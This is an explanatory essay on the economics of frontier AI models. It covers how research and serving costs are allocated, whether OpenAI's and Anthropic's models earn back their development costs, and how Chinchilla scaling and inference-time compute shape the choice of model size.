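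There is only a rough guess for Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 under a heading that mainly covers shared AI research but also includes some legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of about a million H100s for research, which would be nearly two thirds of its estimated capacity.

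The share of compute a developer uses for inference depends on whether its customer demand or its research ambitions are growing faster. That share has recently risen at one of the two largest independent developers and fallen at the other, though research spending has not fallen at either.

### Which development cost should be spread over the users?

The average cost of a session is F/Q + c, where F is the one-time cost of developing the model, Q is the number of sessions and c is the cost of serving one session. F could include only the final training run, all research since the previous model, or all research including the failures. For OpenAI in 2024, this choice changes F by a factor of ten, and the development cost per session, F/Q, changes by the same factor.

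Counting only the final run makes sense for someone who already knows how to build the model. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could reproduce the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost. The cost of the final run is also the right figure for a developer that has finished its experiments and is deciding whether to go ahead with the run, because the money for the experiments is already spent. Outsiders can often estimate this cost from a model's size and training data, which is probably why it is quoted so often. But a developer at the frontier can't produce a new model for the cost of the final run alone. If OpenAI had set its prices to recover only the cost of its final runs, it would have recovered about a tenth of what it spent on research compute.

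Counting all research spending since the previous model gives a closer estimate of what a developer has to earn from a model. A company that replaces its model every year has to earn about a year's worth of research spending from each one to keep doing so.

It is hard to decide which research belongs to which model. DeepSeek tested two of V3's main features in V2, so some of V3's research happened before V2 came out. OpenAI also spreads the cost of research over several years in its accounts. On Epoch AI's assumption, it charged $4 billion of research compute to 2024 although it spent $5 billion. Several models can also share one base model. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built its o-series reasoning models on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using additional compute equal to 1% to 30% of what the base models took. If the cost of each reasoning model included the full cost of its base model, OpenAI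 would count that cost several times. It is easier to pool the research costs from a period and divide them by the total number of sessions that the resulting models serve.

Revenue from released models also has to cover failed experiments, even though one could argue that those experiments added nothing to the models customers use. Researchers run experiments because they don't know which ideas will work, and ruling out the bad ones is part of finding the good ones. An oil company likewise has to pay for its dry wells with revenue from the wells that produce. Llama 4 Behemoth will never have paying customers, so Meta can recover its cost only from other products.

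The best reason to leave failures out of a model's cost is that some companies have more of them than others. A better-run or luckier rival might build an equivalent model with fewer, so one developer's total doesn't show what such a model has to cost. Some research is also meant for models that are years away, and counting it toward the current model overstates that model's cost.

For a developer trying to cover its costs, F should include the cost of all research, even failures, spread over every model that benefits from it. For a newcomer, F is the cost of the final run plus the experiments and failures that it can't avoid by learning from others. That amount is somewhere between the cost of the final run alone and the cost of all research, and nobody can calculate it from earlier developers' accounts.

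Research compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cost between 4.4 and 10.4 times as much as their final training runs, so the tenfold figure assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3 is near the top of the range. At 4.4 times, V3 would have cost about $25 million to develop, and serving it at February 2025 traffic levels would have cost as much after about 280 days. The ratios cover a year of models at each company, so applying them to a single model is crude. R1 and DeepSeek's later models presumably drew on the same research, so part of its cost should be attributed to them.

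Research compute is only part of the cost of development, which also includes salaries and data. OpenAI reported $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, of which compute made up about $8 billion. Spread over 100 billion sessions, the $8 billion would add 8 cents to each and the full $19 billion would add 19 cents. Compute spending is also growing fast. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's compute budget for 2026 at $50 billion. If half of that again goes to research, research compute alone will add 25 cents to each of 100 billion sessions.

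## Does a model earn back its development cost before it is replaced?

A developer can lose money every year even if every model it releases makes a profit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman have both argued that their industry works this way. In their account, each model brings in more than it cost to develop, but the company spends much more than that surplus on the next, larger model.

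Amodei gave a simplified example in an August 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and customers pay $200 million to use it in 2024. In 2024 the company also trains a second model for $1 billion. That model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on a third.

| Year | Revenue from the current model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
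|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The first two models each return twice their cost, for a combined profit of $1.1 billion. The company has still lost $8.9 billion over the three years, because it has spent $10 billion on a model that nobody has used yet. If spending then stayed at $10 billion a year and the third model also returned twice its cost, the company would make a profit of $10 billion in 2026.

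The table leaves out the cost of serving. Only gross profit, the revenue left after serving costs, can repay development. When revenue is twice the development cost, the model needs a gross margin of at least 50% to break even. At a 30% margin, the $100 million model would produce $60 million of gross profit and never recover the other $40 million of its development cost.

The example also shows how much depends on the newest model. By the end of 2025, the third model accounts for 90% of all the company's development spending to date. If it brought in $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the loss on it would be more than four times the profit on the first two.

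### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, which they published through Epoch AI in January 2026 and revised in March, mainly to raise their estimate of inference costs. OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, so they counted revenue from everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its main model, including older models such as GPT-4o. That period ran from August 7 to December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

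OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. The authors estimated from this growth that revenue averaged about $1.5 billion a month during the four months, or $6 billion in total.

For inference, they started from a press report that OpenAI kept 33% of its 2025 revenue after paying for the computing, which implies that inference cost about $8.8 billion that year. They assumed that inference costs rose in line with revenue, so about $4.1 billion of this fell in GPT-5's four months. They then added $0.2 billion for servers and networking. This gives a gross profit of about $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30%.

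Other running costs used up that profit. The authors estimate about $1 billion for staff, most of it in shares, $500 million for sales and marketing, and $200 million for legal, office and administrative costs. OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or roughly $1.2 billion. The authors exclude this payment from their margins because it splits revenue between the two companies and has little to do with what the models cost to run.

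Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months between the release of o3, an earlier reasoning model, in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5. The $2 billion of gross profit covers two fifths of that.

The estimates are rough, but the gap between gross profit and development cost is too wide for their errors to close. The 90% range for the gross margin runs from 25% to 45%, and even 45% would give only $2.7 billion of gross profit. OpenAI would have needed a margin of 83% to repay $5 billion from $6 billion of revenue. The $5 billion estimate may also be too low, because it assumes $15 billion of research and development in 2025, while OpenAI's accounts show $19 billion. If the two totals cover the same items, research and development in the four months before GPT-5 cost about $6.3 billion.

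### Which research did GPT-5 need?

Research spending is hard to assign to any one model, including GPT-5, and the authors call their four-month window illustrative. GPT-5 drew on work for o1 and o3, much of which OpenAI did before April, while some of the spending between April and August went to ideas that only later models used. Revenue is also hard to assign, because people still using GPT-4o paid part of the $6 billion.

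GPT-5 was very profitable if its development cost includes only final training runs and not the experiments behind them. OpenAI's research compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, or $2.7 billion over four months. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as they did in 2024, they cost about $270 million, and GPT-5's gross profit would cover them seven times over.

Comparing whole years makes the choice of window less important. At the same 33% margin, OpenAI's gross profit for 2025 was about $4.3 billion, less than the roughly $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024, excluding salaries. Even this comparison overstates how well the models earn back their cost, because research spending was much lower in 2024 than in 2025 and the gross profit includes every model on sale in 2025.

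### OpenAI without its research

OpenAI's 2025 accounts can be used to check the claim that only research makes the company unprofitable. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The writer Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, which OpenAI didn't publish, and the Financial Times verified his reporting.

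Excluding the $19 billion of research and development, OpenAI's costs were about $15 billion, which is $2 billion more than its revenue. Payments to Microsoft could explain the difference if the $15 billion includes them, since at 20% of revenue they would come to $2.6 billion. So OpenAI came close to breaking even before research, much as the GPT-5 study estimated, and had almost nothing left to pay for research.

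Serving free users greatly lowers OpenAI's gross margin. The GPT-5 study cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which around $4.5 billion went to serving paying users. Counting only the paying users' share of the computing, the gross margin would be about 66% instead of 33%. Some free users later subscribe, and OpenAI may have booked part of the cost of serving free users as marketing. Two companies that run identical services can therefore report very different gross margins, depending on how they book that cost.

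### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October to list its shares, gives a more favourable picture. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.334 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 201% of its $1.163 billion revenue. In the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, it spent $8.945 billion on compute, or 55% of its $16.286 billion revenue. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods, while compute spending grew less than fourfold.

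These figures include research as well as serving. The half-year figures also combine two very different quarters. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $2.08 for every dollar of compute, and subtracting the second quarter from the half-year gives the first-quarter figures. An amended filing in November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that quarter's revenue and operating results, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports the compute expense.

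| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. In the third quarter, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion, so compute costs rose by about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on renting $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The charge used no cash, and without it Anthropic would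 have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Short-notice compute matters more, because a company growing this fast may need it again. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave up about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters through discounts and lower prices on new models. That is 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, but about the size of the operating loss.

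The far larger losses in headlines are net losses. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.748 billion, compared with an operating loss of $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.388 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing instruments. Investors can exchange convertible notes for shares, so the notes become more valuable when the company does. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company, even though it hasn't paid out any money. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion included another $21.9 billion from these revaluations.

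These revaluations affect how much of Anthropic each investor owns and have no bearing on whether customers pay enough to cover a model's costs, so the operating result is the one to use here. The cash figures also look much better than the net loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised from investors and $131 billion still on hand, which suggests that Anthropic has used only about $10 billion in its history.

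### What the 85% margin measures

Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, as Kahn reported, which gives a gross margin of 85%. That matches the figure in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter for The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published when the prospectus came out. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, by 许, relays a discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts also put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85%, but its "compute margin" at 41%. The compute margin is close to the 45% of first-half revenue that remained after all compute costs.

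So the 85% leaves out research, sales and administration, and it says nothing about whether Anthropic as a whole makes money.

The accounts roughly separate serving from research by listing cost of revenue and research and development on different lines. Sacra warns against inferring a gross margin from the compute and infrastructure expense because it covers both serving and research.

The 85% gross margin could be too high if Anthropic records the cost of serving free users elsewhere. If it spent as much on free users as on paying customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, its gross margin would be about 71%. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, so it probably spends less than that on free users.

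Sales through cloud companies complicate any comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic counts the full price of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The difference is large because Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's marketplaces in the first half of 2026. It matters much less when comparing Anthropic's results with those of a year earlier. On the same calculation, Anthropic's gross margin was about 12% in the first half of 2025.

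### Did Anthropic's models repay their development?

With an 85% margin, Anthropic had $13.9 billion of gross profit in the first half of 2026, more than the $9.7 billion it spent on research and development in the same six months. Under Amodei's argument, gross profit has to cover less than that, because the models on sale in those months only have to repay research done before their release.

Anthropic's research and development spending in the second half of 2025 has to be estimated. The company's compute and infrastructure cost about $5.0 billion in that period, 56% of what they cost in the next six months. If research and development spending grew at the same rate, it was about $5.4 billion in the earlier period. It may have been lower, since research seems to have taken a growing share of the compute.

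Other expenses, such as sales and administration, came to about $4.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting them from the gross profit leaves $9.0 billion, which is 1.7 times the estimated $5.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on new research, which left it with its $0.7 billion operating loss.

This is very close to Amodei's example, on a smaller scale. The current models brought in more than the previous round of research cost, but slightly less than the next round cost. His argument would not have held for Anthropic a year earlier, because its gross profit in the first half of 2025 was roughly $140 million, less than the cost of even a modest research programme. The argument fits Anthropic in 2026 but not OpenAI in 2025, and one good half-year is not enough to show that it will continue to fit Anthropic.

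### An asset that loses its value in months

A developer can also spread a model's cost over the months it lasts instead of over its sessions. Sevilla and colleagues suggest treating frontier models this way, as infrastructure that depreciates very quickly.

Spreading GPT-5's $5 billion development cost over four months comes to $1.25 billion a month, against gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month. Over twelve months, the cost would fall to $0.42 billion a month, and GPT-5 would have made a profit with the same customers. It would have broken even at ten months. If revenue had kept roughly tripling each year, as OpenAI's had, eight months would have been enough, but a company that kept selling GPT-5 unchanged could hardly have expected that growth. By one account, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months.

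Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from recent models. Those released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, according to both Lorica and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*. In the SemiAnalysis discussion, Jordan Nanos attributed the rest to large companies that take time to upgrade. Old models can stay on sale for years, but a model that hasn't earned back its development cost after about six months has little revenue still to come.

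A high margin helps a model earn back its development cost before it is replaced. Anthropic made a gross profit of about $2.3 billion a month in the first half, so it needed just over four months to cover six months of research at its current cost. OpenAI had a 33% margin in 2025 and made $4.3 billion in profit from inference. If its revenue had stayed flat, it would have needed about four and a half years to cover that year's $19 billion in research costs.

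Some of the value of developing a model remains after the model is replaced. Researchers keep what they learned, and customers usually move to the same company's next model. In the third quarter of 2026, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier spent about nine times as much as they had then, by the company's measure of net revenue retention. Writing off the investment over four months, as in the GPT-5 calculation, therefore overstates how fast it loses value. These customers aren't locked in, however. Many of Anthropic's largest ones can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end, and 5% to 7% of its recent revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

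### When a loss is still a good investment

Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a mistake, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and persuade investors to pay for the next one, and its research carries over to later models. They compare OpenAI with Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually, and serving the same model gets cheaper over time. OpenAI had also begun to show advertisements to some free users, which they think could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year. If few companies can stay at the frontier, those that do may also be able to charge more.

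This depends on revenue outgrowing the cost of research. The paper raises the possibility that research costs will grow along with revenue. The Uber comparison is weakest here, because Uber didn't have to rebuild its product every few months at several times the previous cost.

Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so a developer that stopped releasing new ones would soon lose most of its sales to rivals. Some of the next model's cost is therefore needed just to keep existing customers, like replacing a worn-out machine, and only the rest is investment in growth. Amodei's example instead treats the spending as an investment the company chooses to make, so that in principle it could skip the $10 billion model and keep the profit from the $1 billion one. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the cost is replacement and how much is growth. If most of it is replacement,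 the yearly loss is a better guide to the business than the profit on each model.

Either way, if a model returns 1.7 times its development cost after other expenses, the next one can cost up to 1.7 times as much before the company makes a loss. By the estimate above, Anthropic's research spending grew about 1.8-fold, and it made a small loss. OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of $50 billion is about three times what it spent in 2025. If its research spending grows as fast, its models would have to return about three times their development cost for the company to break even. GPT-5's gross profit was 0.4 times OpenAI's research spending in the four months before its release.

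Developers also commit to much of their next round of spending before they know how much revenue the current model will bring in. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the compute it has already contracted for. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion on an annualized basis. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the previous one. Another four quarters of 47% growth would bring it to about $317 billion a year. Growth of 20% a quarter would still more than double revenue in a year, but only to $141 billion.

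## How does expected use change the way a model is trained?

In practice, a developer chooses the training cost F and the serving cost c together, before training starts, even though they appear as separate numbers in the formula for the average cost of a session, F/Q + c. The developer can train a small model on a great deal of text, which raises the training cost but makes every answer cheaper. Or it can spend less on training and have the model use more computation on each answer. Which option costs less depends on how much people will use the model.

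### The Chinchilla law

Developers judge a training run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls predictably as models grow and train on more text. They advised using most extra compute to make models larger, so a developer with ten times the compute would make its model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

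Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters reduces A/N^α by 21%, and doubling the tokens reduces B/D^β by 18%.

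Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and scored higher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, now usually called the Chinchilla law.

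The rule minimises the cost of training alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a fixed training budget. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a smaller model is cheaper to run, but they didn't include that saving in the cost they minimised.

### Adding the cost of serving

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* turns the problem around. It fixes the loss and looks for the cheapest way to train and serve a model that reaches it. If the model will process T tokens for users over its life, the developer should minimise

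6ND + 2NT

among all the combinations of N and D that give the required loss.

Take two models with the same loss, where model 1 is larger and model 2 is smaller but trained on more text. Their total compute is equal when

6·N1·D1 + 2·N1·T = 6·N2·D2 + 2·N2·T

Solving for T gives the break-even volume:

T = 3(N2·D2 − N1·D1) / (N1 − N2)

The top of the fraction reflects the extra training the smaller model needs, and the bottom reflects what it saves on each token served. The smaller model is cheaper overall if more than T tokens are served.

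By the published constants, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 2.36 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.937. A model with 17.5 billion parameters reaches the same loss after 5.22 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 5.48 × 10²³ operations instead of 4.96 × 10²³, about 11% more. At the $1.87 per 10¹⁸ operations used earlier, the difference is about $98,000. The smaller model needs half as much arithmetic for each token served, so the savings offset the extra training after 1.5 trillion served tokens. DeepSeek's service processed that many in three and a half days in February 2025.

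No simple formula gives the best model size, so *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds it numerically. The table shows the results of doing the same for a loss of 1.937, with total compute in units of 10²³ operations.

| Tokens served | 35-billion model | 17.5-billion model | Cheapest model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | 5.0 | 5.5 | 29 billion parameters, 2.8 trillion tokens |
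| 1.5 trillion | 6.0 | 6.0 | 24 billion parameters, 3.4 trillion tokens |
| 10 trillion | 12.0 | 9.0 | 16 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens |
| 50 trillion | 40.0 | 23.0 | 10 billion parameters, 13 trillion tokens |

A developer that picks the smaller model and attracts hardly any users wastes about a tenth of its compute. If it picks the larger model and serves 50 trillion tokens, it uses 74% more compute than it would have with the 17.5-billion-parameter model.

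In one of the paper's examples, a developer that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can cut its total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. In another, the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The best choice is then a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%.

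Small models pay off sooner when measured in dollars than in compute, because an operation costs more in serving than in training. At DeepSeek's costs, it was about 1.7 times as expensive, which would lower the break-even point in the example from 1.5 trillion tokens to 0.9 trillion. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* finds a much larger effect. For 2 trillion served tokens, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters takes only 1.3% more compute than the best alternative of equal quality but costs 36% more. That result assumes chips reach 1% of their peak speed when writing answers, far below DeepSeek's 14%. Such a low speed fits a service with small batches.

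The calculation also assumes that the developer knows T before training begins. Few do, and a newcomer knows least of all.

### How reliable are the constants?

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit behind the constants. They recovered the sizes, compute and losses of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the points in one of the original charts. The published constants fitted those points badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded them too much (β was 0.2849 before rounding) and their fitting program had stopped before finding the best values. The constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla used 20, the ratio supported by the other two methods in the original paper.

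Besiroglu and colleagues' own values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Using these values changes the worked example a great deal.

| Constants | Larger model | Smaller model with the same loss | Extra training compute | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 35 billion, 2.36 trillion tokens | 17.5 billion, 5.22 trillion tokens | 11% | 1.5 trillion tokens |
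| Corrected | 35 billion, 2.36 trillion tokens | 17.5 billion, 12.4 trillion tokens | 163% | 23 trillion tokens |
| Corrected | 67 billion, 1.23 trillion tokens | 33.4 billion, 3.11 trillion tokens | 26% | 1.9 trillion tokens |

With the corrected constants, halving the 35-billion-parameter model takes 2.6 times the training compute and saves compute overall only after 23 trillion served tokens. But by those constants, the 35-billion model is already smaller than the best one for its training budget, which would have 67 billion parameters. Halving the 67-billion model takes 26% more training compute and breaks even at 1.9 trillion served tokens. So the first cut in size takes fairly little extra training compute under either set of constants, but how much further a developer should go depends heavily on which set is right.

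*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also re-examined the original advice on balancing model size and the amount of training text, and found it robust. However, the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

Very long training also takes the formula outside its original data, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* tested 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling, but formulas fitted only to the shorter runs overestimated how much the extra text helped. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the example would see about 300 tokens per parameter even with the published constants, so it probably needs more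 text than the formula suggests.

A model also needs a minimum number of parameters to reach a given loss, because its loss can't fall below E + A/N^α however much text it is trained on. With the corrected constants, a model would need at least about 10 billion parameters to match the 67-billion-parameter one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that puts the practical minimum higher, at around 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size.

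Developers nonetheless now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, nearly 1,900 per parameter. With the same compute as Llama 3 8B, the 20-token rule would have given a 77-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would presumably have been better, but serving each token would have taken almost ten times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size.

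### Paying in training or paying per answer

The cost of an answer depends on how a model is used as well as on its size. A developer can get better results from a model that cost less to train by having it reason at length before it replies, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that, for the same performance, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly ten times as much compute for serving, and vice versa.

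Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. Ten times as much training would let it serve the same users with a tenth of the compute, for a total of 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. If training used more compute than serving, the developer would save compute by training less and using more for serving. The total is lowest when training and serving use equal amounts.

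The exchange rate needn't be one to one. Suppose p orders of magnitude more training save q orders of magnitude of serving (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). At the cheapest point, a small step in either direction changes the total by nothing, so the extra training must cost exactly what it saves in serving:

p × training compute = q × serving compute

Training then takes a share q/(p + q) of the total. If ten times more training cut serving by a factor of 100, training should take two thirds of the total. Training or serving should get ten times as much as the other only if the exchange rate between them is extremely lopsided.

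Ruiloba Portilla measured the exchange rate on newer models and estimates that cutting training compute tenfold raises serving compute about 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The token counts behind this estimate show a smaller difference. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with ten times as much needed 111,300, a 14-fold difference, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. By the formula, training should take 58% of the compute at the first rate and 54% at the second, so the choice of rate makes little difference to the result.

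In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half for inference, while Anthropic used about 60% for research. Both splits seem to match the rule, but this may be a coincidence, because the rule is about the cost of training a model, and final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If that share held in 2025, OpenAI spent around $0.8 billion on final runs and $8 billion on inference. Perhaps experiments should count as training, because a larger final run needs larger experiments. The rule also assumes perfect foresight, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and OpenAI may have underestimated demand, since its inference spending grew more than fourfold in a year.

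Generating more tokens per answer also has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at every token budget. How well extra tokens make up for less training also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's, while on the easier tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Long answers seem to be a poor substitute for training when the work is difficult, which is the work customers pay most for.

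### Many attempts with a small model

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 10% of the time on a given question has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the Chinchilla law to cover this. They added a term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows:

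L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

When training and answering each have a fixed compute budget, a smaller model can make more attempts at each question. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and making k attempts takes 2Nk operations per token, so halving N doubles the number of attempts the answering budget allows. The best model is therefore much smaller than Chinchilla's rule suggests and is trained on many more tokens.

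The researchers tested this on 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. They compared the best heavily trained small model with the best Chinchilla-style model that used the same training compute. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the inference budget allowed a 37-million-parameter model about 27 attempts and a 455-million-parameter model about two. The smaller model scored 49.9% and the larger one 27.3%. The small models scored higher on all eight tasks. They also scored higher after fine-tuning, which the researchers tried on three of the tasks, though the best ratio of training text to parameters became less extreme.

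These are tiny models and easy tasks, and the scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, whereas a user also has to know which attempt that is. Finding it takes little work for a program with automatic tests or a proof that a computer can check, but for legal advice it may take more work than producing the answer. Epoch AI reproduces estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson that make the same distinction. When answers are easy to check, repeated sampling can replace up to three orders of magnitude of training compute, using six orders of magnitude more inference compute, but it can replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute when checking is difficult.

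### Reinforcement learning moves costs both ways

Generating a model's trial answers during reinforcement learning is also inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes it from inference done for customers. A developer pays for the trial answers once, so their cost belongs in F, while the cost of answering customers belongs in c.

Reinforcement learning can make a model's final training run much cheaper. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let a developer cut pre-training, the main phase of learning from text, about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would achieve the same performance, reducing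 the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million. Total development may not get cheaper, though, because the new methods need more experiments. OpenAI's research compute rose in 2025 even as its main model's final run shrank.

Reasoning models generate more text per answer, and the added serving cost offsets part of the saving on training. If each answer costs one cent more to serve, the $180 million saved on training is gone after 18 billion answers. A service with a billion monthly users could reach that number in a couple of months, while a newcomer serving 100 million answers a year would pay only $1 million more per year. The actual difference per answer could be smaller or even negative, because a model with less pre-training is often smaller and cheaper per token.

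Researchers disagree about how long the extra serving cost will last. Ord argues from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If so, developers would do better to pay for longer answers than for more of this training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from this training come largely through longer answers, but doubts the 10,000-fold estimate because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, there are few data points, and better methods can more than double the gain from a given increase in training. Epoch AI also notes that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly after a model first reaches it, so an answer that is expensive at launch may soon be affordable.

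A developer must also decide how much of its training budget to spend on reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues studied this with chess, where a computer can check every move, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pre-trained models on human games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting reinforcement learning too early helped little, because a weak model rarely finds a good move to learn from.

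Those are shares of operations, not of money. On Epoch AI's assumptions, an operation costs about twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, so 28% of the operations would take 44% of the money. A developer minimising spending would presumably choose a smaller share than Shen and colleagues found. Serving costs seem a more likely reason than reinforcement learning for developers to train small models for longer, because the best balance between size and text in Shen and colleagues' results stayed close to Chinchilla's.

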